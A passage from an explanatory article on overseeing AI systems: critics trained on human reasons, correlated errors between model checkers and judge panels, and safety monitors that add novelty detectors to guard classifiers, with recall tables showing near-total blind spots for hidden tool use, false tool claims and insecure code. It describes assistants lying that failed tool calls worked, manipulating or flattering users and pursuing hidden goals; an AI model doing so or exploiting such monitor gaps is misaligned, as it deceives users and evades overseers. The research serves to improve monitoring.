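| Correct verdicts and matching reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

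On creative writing, which a different group of people had annotated, the new reward mostly prevented a decline. The critic's reasons were hardly closer to people's than they had been before training.

Human reasons are expensive to collect, and most preference data have none. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train on 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. From the human critiques, a helper model learns to list the points that a good critique of a given pair of answers should cover. A second helper marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. With m, u and e points of each kind, a correct verdict earns a bonus proportional to

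2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give 6/9, or 0.67. If the critic gets a comparison wrong on every attempt, it is shown the list of points and its mistakes and tries again, but it isn't told which answer people preferred. The helpers are needed only in training.

A 4-billion-parameter critic trained with *EnGRICH* averaged 69.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% when training rewarded only correct verdicts. The rationale-consistency method also reached 65.9%, but it could use only the 12,000 comparisons that had human critiques. With a 12-billion-parameter critic, removing the bonus for good reasons raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing each critique with a human one.

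Both methods reward a critic for giving the reasons that people gave, so the critic gets no reward for finding a real fault that people overlooked. This is a serious limitation for a critic meant to find errors in answers that people have rated flawless. Planted bugs and program tests avoid the problem because they show that a fault exists even if most reviewers would miss it. However, they only work for tasks where someone can plant a fault or run a test.

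## When models agree on a wrong label

In many checks on AI systems, a second model reviews the first model's labels, and a person looks only at the cases where the two disagree. A critic that raises no objection is treated as agreeing. If two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so this check can catch the error, but it misses errors that both models make. For example, if two classifiers both learned to go by the background, both will label a cow in the desert "camel", and no person will check the photograph.

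Disagreement is still worth checking. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a wrong translation that had passed as correct was discovered only because a second model, tried for cost reasons, gave a different result. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores the first model's answer by how improbable it is under a second model. The score can flag errors that the first model makes with full confidence, but not errors to which the second model also assigns high probability.

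### How much two models' errors overlap

False agreement is the event that two models both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, break its rate into two parts. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Count an error as 1 and a correct rejection as 0. The covariance of the two models' errors is the rate at which both are 1, minus p₁p₂. It also equals ρ times the two standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). The false agreement rate is therefore

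FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. FA can't exceed min(p₁, p₂), because the models can't share more errors than the better one makes. The models disagree on the rest of the better model's errors, so disagreement exposes a fraction 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂) of that model's errors.

Suppose the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and both check 1,000 of them. The better model makes 50 errors.

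| Overlap of errors | False agreement | Shared errors | Better model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ρ = 0 | 0.5% | 5 | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| ρ = 0.28 | 2.3% | 23 | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Maximum, ρ = 0.69 | 5% | 50 | None |

Even a correlation of 0.28 more than quadruples the number of shared errors. In the bottom row, the models still disagree on 50 claims, and the better model is right about all of them. Someone reviewing those disagreements might conclude that the check was working, although it had caught none of the better model's errors.

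### Outputs, activations and model families

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models of 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, from five families. Their five datasets of true and false claims covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews. This gave 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models.

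Each model's verdict on a claim was measured in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked if the claim is true. The second was the prediction of a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled claims to predict truth from the model's internal activations. Mass-mean probes use the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and logistic probes use logistic regression.

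Pairs of outputs both accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models said "Yes" too readily. For a fairer comparison, the researchers adjusted each output's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as the mass-mean probe:

| Verdict | p₁p₂ | Added by correlation | False agreement | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% | 0.25 |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% | 0.28 |

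The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent than the outputs' errors. The probes also had labelled training data, which the outputs lacked, so the experiment does not show that activations are generally the better source of verdicts. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better reader's errors.

Developers often pick a checker from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. In these tests, errors were less correlated across families than within them, with an average ρ of 0.26 compared with 0.36 for mass-mean probes, and 0.35 compared with 0.42 for logistic probes. But the rate of false agreement hardly changed. With mass-mean probes it was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them, and with logistic probes it was 8.9% and 8.4%.

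Part of the reason is that two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Without these two models, cross-family pairing lowered false agreement by about one point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic ones.

The formula explains why the benefit is so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing both error rates to 15% while keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers false agreement to 6.8%. Choosing models only for their low correlation can increase false agreement, because the least correlated models may also be weak. This happened on the simple facts, where the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

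### A test that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires correct labels, which are missing when a system labels new inputs. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without using correct labels. They pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, "61 is less than 72" goes with "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models both do this, they share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is called the consistency floor, because false agreement can't be lower.

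Suppose two models check 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and the consistency floor is 6%.

The test misses the other four errors because at least one model gave consistent answers. The hardest case is a shared flip, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If we swapped which claim was true, the verdicts would stay the same and both models would be right. Calculations on unlabelled verdicts therefore can't distinguish the two situations, just as calculations on critics' scores can't reveal an error that all the critics share.

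The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on the models. With ordinary thresholds, the models' outputs contradicted themselves so often that the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. After the researchers corrected for the tendency to say "Yes", it accounted for 30% to 78%. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The lowest figure came from mass-mean probes on questions about passages, where 73% of the false agreement consisted of shared flips. The probes had trained on both claims of each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. The test is therefore least informative for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a developer would most want to use.

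The undetected part can be large. Complements could be built for three datasets besides the simple facts. On those three, with the corrected thresholds, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs both accepted were false, but the floor was only 2% to 11%. A badly written complement also breaks the guarantee. If both claims in a pair are true, two models that correctly accept both will appear to share an error.

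### Finding the errors among agreed claims

The consistency floor gives a minimum rate but does not identify most of the wrong labels. To look for them, the same researchers trained a detector on both models' activations to separate true claims from false ones, using only claims that both models' probes had accepted.

With mass-mean probes, the detector reached an average AUROC of 0.82 on held-out claims from the dataset used to train it. The average fell to 0.64 on unseen datasets, or 0.66 with logistic probes. Some of these results were far worse than guessing, with an AUROC as low as 0.11, so a transferred detector can direct reviewers away from the errors. On the simple-facts dataset, the 10% of agreed claims that the detector ranked most suspicious contained 78% of the false agreements when it had trained on that dataset, and 38% when it had trained on the others.

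A version of the detector trained on one model's activations did just as well, so the detector did not work by comparing the two models. Ranking the same claims with logistic probes trained simply to predict truth raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.90. Predicting truth more accurately therefore helped more than training a detector specifically for shared errors.

A simpler score is the lower of the two probes' confidences in each agreed claim, which requires no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Its AUROC was 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic ones, both better than the transferred detector. Of the 10% of agreed claims with the lowest scores, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. The score is useful for deciding which claims to review first, but it can't help with errors that both probes make with high confidence.

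### Why a larger panel adds little

A majority vote extends the same idea to more models. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, says that if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a large independent panel should still be visibly divided. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, the majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time. Frequent unanimity on hard questions is therefore a reason to suspect that the models share errors, although the votes alone don't show whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong.

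Language models don't make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of this agreement, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as sharing an error. But Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found in an exploratory check that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

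The estimate that nine judges carry about two independent votes comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct label was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli calculated the effective number of votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, it is 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The formula is equivalent to the one for averaging reward models, and it describes the noise in an average of the judges' errors, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a vote.

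Kohli therefore also simulated judges with the same error patterns who voted independently, allowing for the difficulty of each item:

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
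| Better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first task, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more correlated. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

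People disagree on many of these items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. This is not the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from testing 15 models on 305 multiple-choice legal questions. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When several models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

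The weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, and the worst of them scored 0.577. The vote still did much better than the models' average accuracy of about 0.75, so voting is a reasonable choice when you don't know which model is best. But 15 independent voters with that average accuracy would have a correct majority about 98% of the time, so weak models alone can't explain the result.

### Errors that pairwise correlation misses

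Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general, and a small example shows why. Three models answer four yes-or-no questions, in one of two ways:

| Question | Panel A: models that are wrong | Panel B: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All three |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
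| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both panels, each model is wrong on half of the questions and each pair is wrong together on one question in four, so the pairwise error correlations are all zero. But in panel A at least one model is right on every question, while in panel B every model is wrong on question 1. If β is the share of questions on which every model is wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. This limit is 100% for panel A and 75% for panel B. A majority vote reaches the limit in panel B, but in panel A it gets only question 1 right.

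Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the exact ratio between the two rates is uncertain. A correct answer from one of the models is also little use if nobody knows which answer it is. On another set of questions, at least one model was right on 97% and the best single model was right on 92%, but programs trained to pick a model for each question did barely better than that model.

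When several models fail on the same input, the failure is less dangerous if their wrong answers differ, because the disagreement is a sign of error. Mathematics problems with open answers allow many different mistakes, which may help explain why voting does well in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). In that paper, consensus among several models chose correct solutions more often than four trained critics did on all four benchmarks, and larger panels did better. The comparison shows that a vote can select answers better than a reward model, but not that agreed answers are safe to accept without checking.

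### Two kinds of judge with the same errors

A checker with a different design might make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, using seven benchmarks with human judgments. They compared two "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, with language models that reason and explain their verdicts. The decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text.

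Three language models gave verdicts on the 84 items where Jev made its most confident errors on graded criteria. Of these 252 verdicts, 96.0% matched Jev's wrong answer. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. For Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

The human raters may have had information that the models lacked, because they worked from each benchmark's original instructions while the models worked from rewritten versions. The raters also disagreed with each other on most of the items that Jev confidently got wrong. These points don't make the models' agreement more reassuring, because a developer who saw only the models' verdicts would have taken these labels as confirmed.

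The overlap in errors limits how much accuracy a second judge can add. The researchers simulated a system that kept a decision model's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. With the cheaper language models, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold. The system often saved money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

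### What reduces shared errors

Using a more accurate checker has the strongest support. False agreement can't exceed the better model's error rate, however correlated the errors are, and accuracy accounted for nearly all of the improvement from outputs to probes. Kim and colleagues found that better models make more similar errors, which weakens this benefit but need not cancel it. Suppose two models each improve from a 20% error rate to 10%, while their error correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6. False agreement falls from 8.8% to 6.4%, but the share of each model's errors that disagreement exposes also falls, from 56% to 36%.

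Outside evidence is promising because it need not share the models' mistakes. In one case, a single software test refuted a claimed security flaw that more than 80 AI agents had endorsed. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave judges access to web search and code execution. One test used pairs of long factual answers, with errors planted in one answer of each pair. Fact-checking by web search raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt. With a more elaborate prompt, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, and tools did not help in every test. The study measured accuracy, not how often judges made the same errors, so it is only indirect evidence that tools reduce shared errors. A language model also interpreted the search results, so two judges could still misread the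 same page in the same way.

Diversity among models can help if it does not reduce their accuracy. Chen found that, among models of similar quality, the panel with less correlated errors did better. By Kohli's formula, lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. People may be more independent, since panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three tasks where Kohli estimated this. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it does not account for errors that particular people tend to share.

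A developer can't assume that models with different names or designs make different errors. Most of these studies used standard benchmarks, so the correlations they found may not hold on out-of-distribution inputs. A developer can measure the overlap in errors directly by labelling a random sample of the new inputs, including those on which the models agree.

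## Combining a safety classifier with a novelty detector

Two safety classifiers trained on similar data can both miss the same harmful conversation. A novelty detector might still flag it, because its score depends on how unusual the conversation is. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* tested this idea in May 2026 with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). The monitor combines a guard model, which estimates how likely a conversation is to be unsafe, with a detector, which measures how far the conversation is from the training data.

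As an example of the problem, the paper describes an assistant that can call software tools. In the training data, every call succeeds and the conversations are labelled "safe". After deployment, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. A guard that learned "tool calls are safe" fits the training data perfectly but labels the lie safe, while a detector may flag the unfamiliar error message.

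### A training set with known gaps

Existing guards may have been trained on any known kind of failure, and the next version's training data would probably include any new kind. The researchers therefore trained their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, though the pretraining data may have included examples of them. To make the conversations, they took user prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection used in safety training, and had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmfulness. A second model then labelled the results safe or unsafe.

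To check whether the test failures had leaked into the training data, the researchers gave a judge model a description of each failure and ran it on samples of the training and test conversations. The descriptions matched 92.8% to 100% of the conversations in each test set and at most 4% of the training conversations, except for attempts to manipulate the user, which the judge found in 7.8% of the guard's training sample. At that rate, the full set would contain about 6,600 such conversations. The paper attributes most of these matches to mistakes by the judge, but the examples of mistakes it prints are test conversations that the judge wrongly excluded. The guard also recognised manipulation far better than the other six failures, so manipulation may not have been entirely new to it.

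### Adding the two scores

The monitor flags a conversation when

S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

is above a threshold. The guard's score is a logit, usually a small number, while typical Mahalanobis distances run from 50 to 100, so λ has to correct for scale as well as set the detector's influence. For any λ, the researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. They then chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe ones. Neither step uses out-of-distribution data.

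Suppose the threshold has to be just above the score of the first conversation below.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | S, λ = 0 | S, λ = 0.1 | S, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | −2 | 75 | −2 | 5.5 | 73 |
| Familiar and unsafe | 3 | 65 | 3 | 9.5 | 68 |
| New and unsafe | −3 | 90 | −3 | 6 | 87 |

With λ = 0 the monitor misses the new unsafe conversation, and with λ = 1 it misses the familiar one. Any λ between about 0.07 and 0.5 catches both, and the rule gives a value just below 0.5.

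The threshold depends on only about 22 examples, which is 1% of MOOD's 2,160 familiar safe conversations. The true false-positive rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

### What the combination caught

The main results use Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters. The paper reports an average recall of 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% for the guard with two detectors. These averages cover eight test sets, including the set of familiar unsafe conversations, which the last column below excludes.

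| Monitor | Familiar unsafe | Published average | Average over the seven new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 90.8% | 38.8% | 31.3% |
| Five guards, highest score | 90.3% | 37.1% | 29.5% |
| Guard + perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 91.3% | 44.8% | 38.1% |
| Guard + both detectors | 91.1% | 45.7% | 39.2% |

The drop from familiar to new failures is therefore larger than the published averages suggest, and the detectors recover only about 8 of the roughly 60 points lost. The gain is also uneven:

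| New kind of failure | Guard | Guard + both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Answering disguised harmful requests | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Reasoning about a hidden harmful goal | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The full combination did worse on the last two kinds than flagging 1% of conversations at random. No method the researchers tried with this model caught as much as 15% of any of the last three.

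One of those methods used a general language model, without safety training, to grade each conversation against written rules. It gave a few familiar safe conversations very bad grades, so the threshold had to be strict. As a result, it caught an average of only 13.6% across the new kinds. With the other five pretrained models in the study, the same method caught nothing.

The five guards failed because their outputs were highly correlated, as expected of copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The researchers used the highest of the five scores. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of safe conversations, so the threshold rises too. If the guards rank conversations in nearly the same order, little else changes. The researchers did not score disagreement between the guards directly, for example by mutual information, so the result does not rule out using an ensemble that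 way.

### When each detector helped

The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. A token is a word or part of one, and its surprise is −ln of the probability the model gave it. If a conversation has 200 tokens with a surprise of 2 each, raising five of them to 8 increases the average only to 2.15, while raising a hundred to 4 increases it to 3. The detector accordingly raised the guard's recall on flattery, where many words are unusual, from 49.9% to 58.6%. It did not help with false claims about tools, which may involve only a few odd tokens in a long conversation.

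The Mahalanobis detector, which uses the guard's last-layer features at the final token, raised recall on disguised requests to 64.7% and on hidden tool use to 8.5%. The researchers compared six ways of extracting the features on the new test sets. The one they chose averaged 38.1% over the seven new kinds, while the other five averaged 31.9% to 33.4%, barely better than the guard alone. There is good reason to expect the final token to work best, since the guard classifies from it. But the researchers seem to have chosen this method after seeing out-of-distribution results, so the gain on unseen failures may be smaller.

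A plot of a larger guard's features partly explains where distance helps. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and the failures farthest from that line had the largest relative gains. But relative gains can be misleading. Recall for insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative gain, yet almost every case still went undetected.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) tried novelty detection without a safety classifier in *Trust The Typical*. They trained their detector on about 40,000 safe English prompts and flagged text that was far from them. On a benchmark of offensive language, a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful examples flagged only 2% of the safe ones. On HH-RLHF, where the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt can differ by a single word, no method they tested, including this detector, did much better than guessing.

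The good results probably overstate how well the method recognises harm. The safe test examples came from the same corpus as the training data and the harmful ones came from other collections, so a detector could tell them apart by source alone. The detector also did well in more than 14 languages, but if the safe examples were all in English, flagging every non-English sentence would also have scored well. Ganguly and colleagues recommend combining novelty detection with a model that reasons about intent.

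### Larger models and more varied training

The next table gives average recall over the seven new kinds for all six pretrained models. Qwen2.5 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Pretrained model | Guard | Guard + both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 28.5% | 37.0% |
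| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 32.9% | 33.3% |

The smallest Qwen guard with detectors did slightly better than a guard about 20 times its size without them. But in the largest Gemma model, the detectors added almost nothing. The researchers suspect that their training settings, which were the same for every size, did not suit that model. The rule for λ may also have contributed, because it excludes any value that loses even one familiar unsafe conversation. With only three sizes per family and a reversal of the trend in one, it is too early to assume that the benefit will grow in much larger models.

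More varied training data helped more than the detectors did. When the researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma guard on six of the seven new kinds of failure and tested it on the remaining one, its average recall was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Varied training also gave higher average recall than the detectors for the other five pretrained models. However, it requires labelled examples of six more kinds of failure, some of which resemble the one being tested. For instance, two of the seven involve deception about tools.

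To separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance, the researchers also trained guards on one extra kind each and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six relevant guards flagged it. Together, these guards caught 47.0%. The single guard trained on all six kinds did clearly better on hidden goals (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool use (40.7% against 23.5%), but slightly worse on three others. The researchers conclude that variety helps only with some failures. The comparison is a little unfair to the single guard, since six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. Insecure code was still almost never caught (1.9%), and the largest Qwen guard caught only 0.5% of hidden tool use after the same varied training.

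Classifiers trained on many sources can also learn to recognise the sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers of malicious prompts on 18 data sets, several of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 on held-out prompts from the same data sets and 0.912 on prompts from a data set left out of training. In a shared task described in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a multilingual safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the shifted test. The team scored 0.66 after replacing it with a language model to classify requests as harmful or not and a set of text patterns to detect refusals, both narrower checks.

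### The cost of flagging harmless novelty

MOOD includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, which the training data do not cover. The guard alone flagged none of them. With the perplexity detector added, 10.9% were flagged, and with the Mahalanobis detector added instead, 98.4% were. When the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data, that rate fell to 7.6% and average recall on unsafe conversations stayed the same.

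Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful in new ways, and its recall equals the average over MOOD's seven new kinds. The last column assumes that 10,000 of the safe conversations are in a language as unfamiliar as Swahili was.

| Monitor | Harmful caught | False alarms, all safe traffic familiar | False alarms, 10,000 in a new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 31 | 9,999 | 9,899 |
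| Guard + Mahalanobis | 38 | 9,999 | 19,739 |
| The same, after 20 examples | 38 | 9,999 | 10,659 |

Even with entirely familiar traffic, only one in 264 of the combined monitor's alarms is correct, and checking them all at two minutes each takes about 335 hours. If no harmless conversations are new, the detector finds seven more harmful ones without adding false alarms. With the new language, it adds about 1,400 false alarms for each of those seven, which falls to about 110 after the 20 examples.

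Allowing fewer false positives removes much of the benefit of adding the novelty detector. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the published average was 44.1% for the guard alone and 50.2% with both detectors. At 0.5%, the averages were 33.7% and 35.5%.

The easy fix for Swahili also has a hidden risk. Once the detector treats Swahili as familiar, the monitor depends mostly on the guard to catch harmful Swahili conversations. MOOD contains no such conversations, so it cannot test whether the guard recognises them, and a guard that passed every Swahili conversation would have a false-positive rate of zero. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that even guards fine-tuned for African languages did better on English. Adding only safe Swahili examples to the guard's own training data could make things worse by teaching it that Swahili means "safe". *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware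 AI, warns that language can become a spurious feature in this way, and its guard was trained on both safe and unsafe examples in 46 languages.

### What to do with flagged conversations

If the monitor blocked everything it flagged, almost every Swahili speaker in this example would lose access. Sending flagged conversations to a more careful check avoids that. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that works this way to detect help with weapons of mass destruction. In one version, a classifier that used little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a more accurate one. The final system, whose first stage used even less compute, flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 conversations in a million.

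*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system in which a small classifier scores requests and a language model checks those with middling scores, about 8% of the total. The two together had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. But this kind of cascade does not escalate requests that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. In the same study, one classifier trained on short prompts missed 87.9% of harmful requests placed inside very long prompts. Adding a novelty score could allow the system to escalate unfamiliar prompts even when their safety score is low.

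If the second check is another guard trained on similar data, it may clear the conversations the detector flagged. A general language model with instructions, access to tool records, or a person would be a better choice, and each should see which of the two scores caused the alarm. Another option is to predict the guard's mistakes directly. *CorrectGuard* (2026) gave language models examples of a guard's right and wrong decisions, then tested them on different data sets. Depending on the guard, the models' predictions of whether it was right were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than assuming it always was.

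A developer can handle some harmless novelty in bulk, since 10,000 Swahili conversations need only one decision and a few dozen labels. An alarm for changes in the whole stream can help spot such groups. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared the guard's latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The alarm detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, after about 40 conversations on average. Most of those shifts replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones, a much larger change than 100 harmful conversations in a million. On varied real traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the threshold.

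Someone still has to label the examples before they go into the training data, and an automatic judge may be least reliable on the unfamiliar ones. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) reports that in an international testing exercise, model judges differed most from human judges in Swahili, Telugu and Hindi. A fluent speaker would be a safer judge than another model for the 20 Swahili conversations that repaired MOOD's detector.
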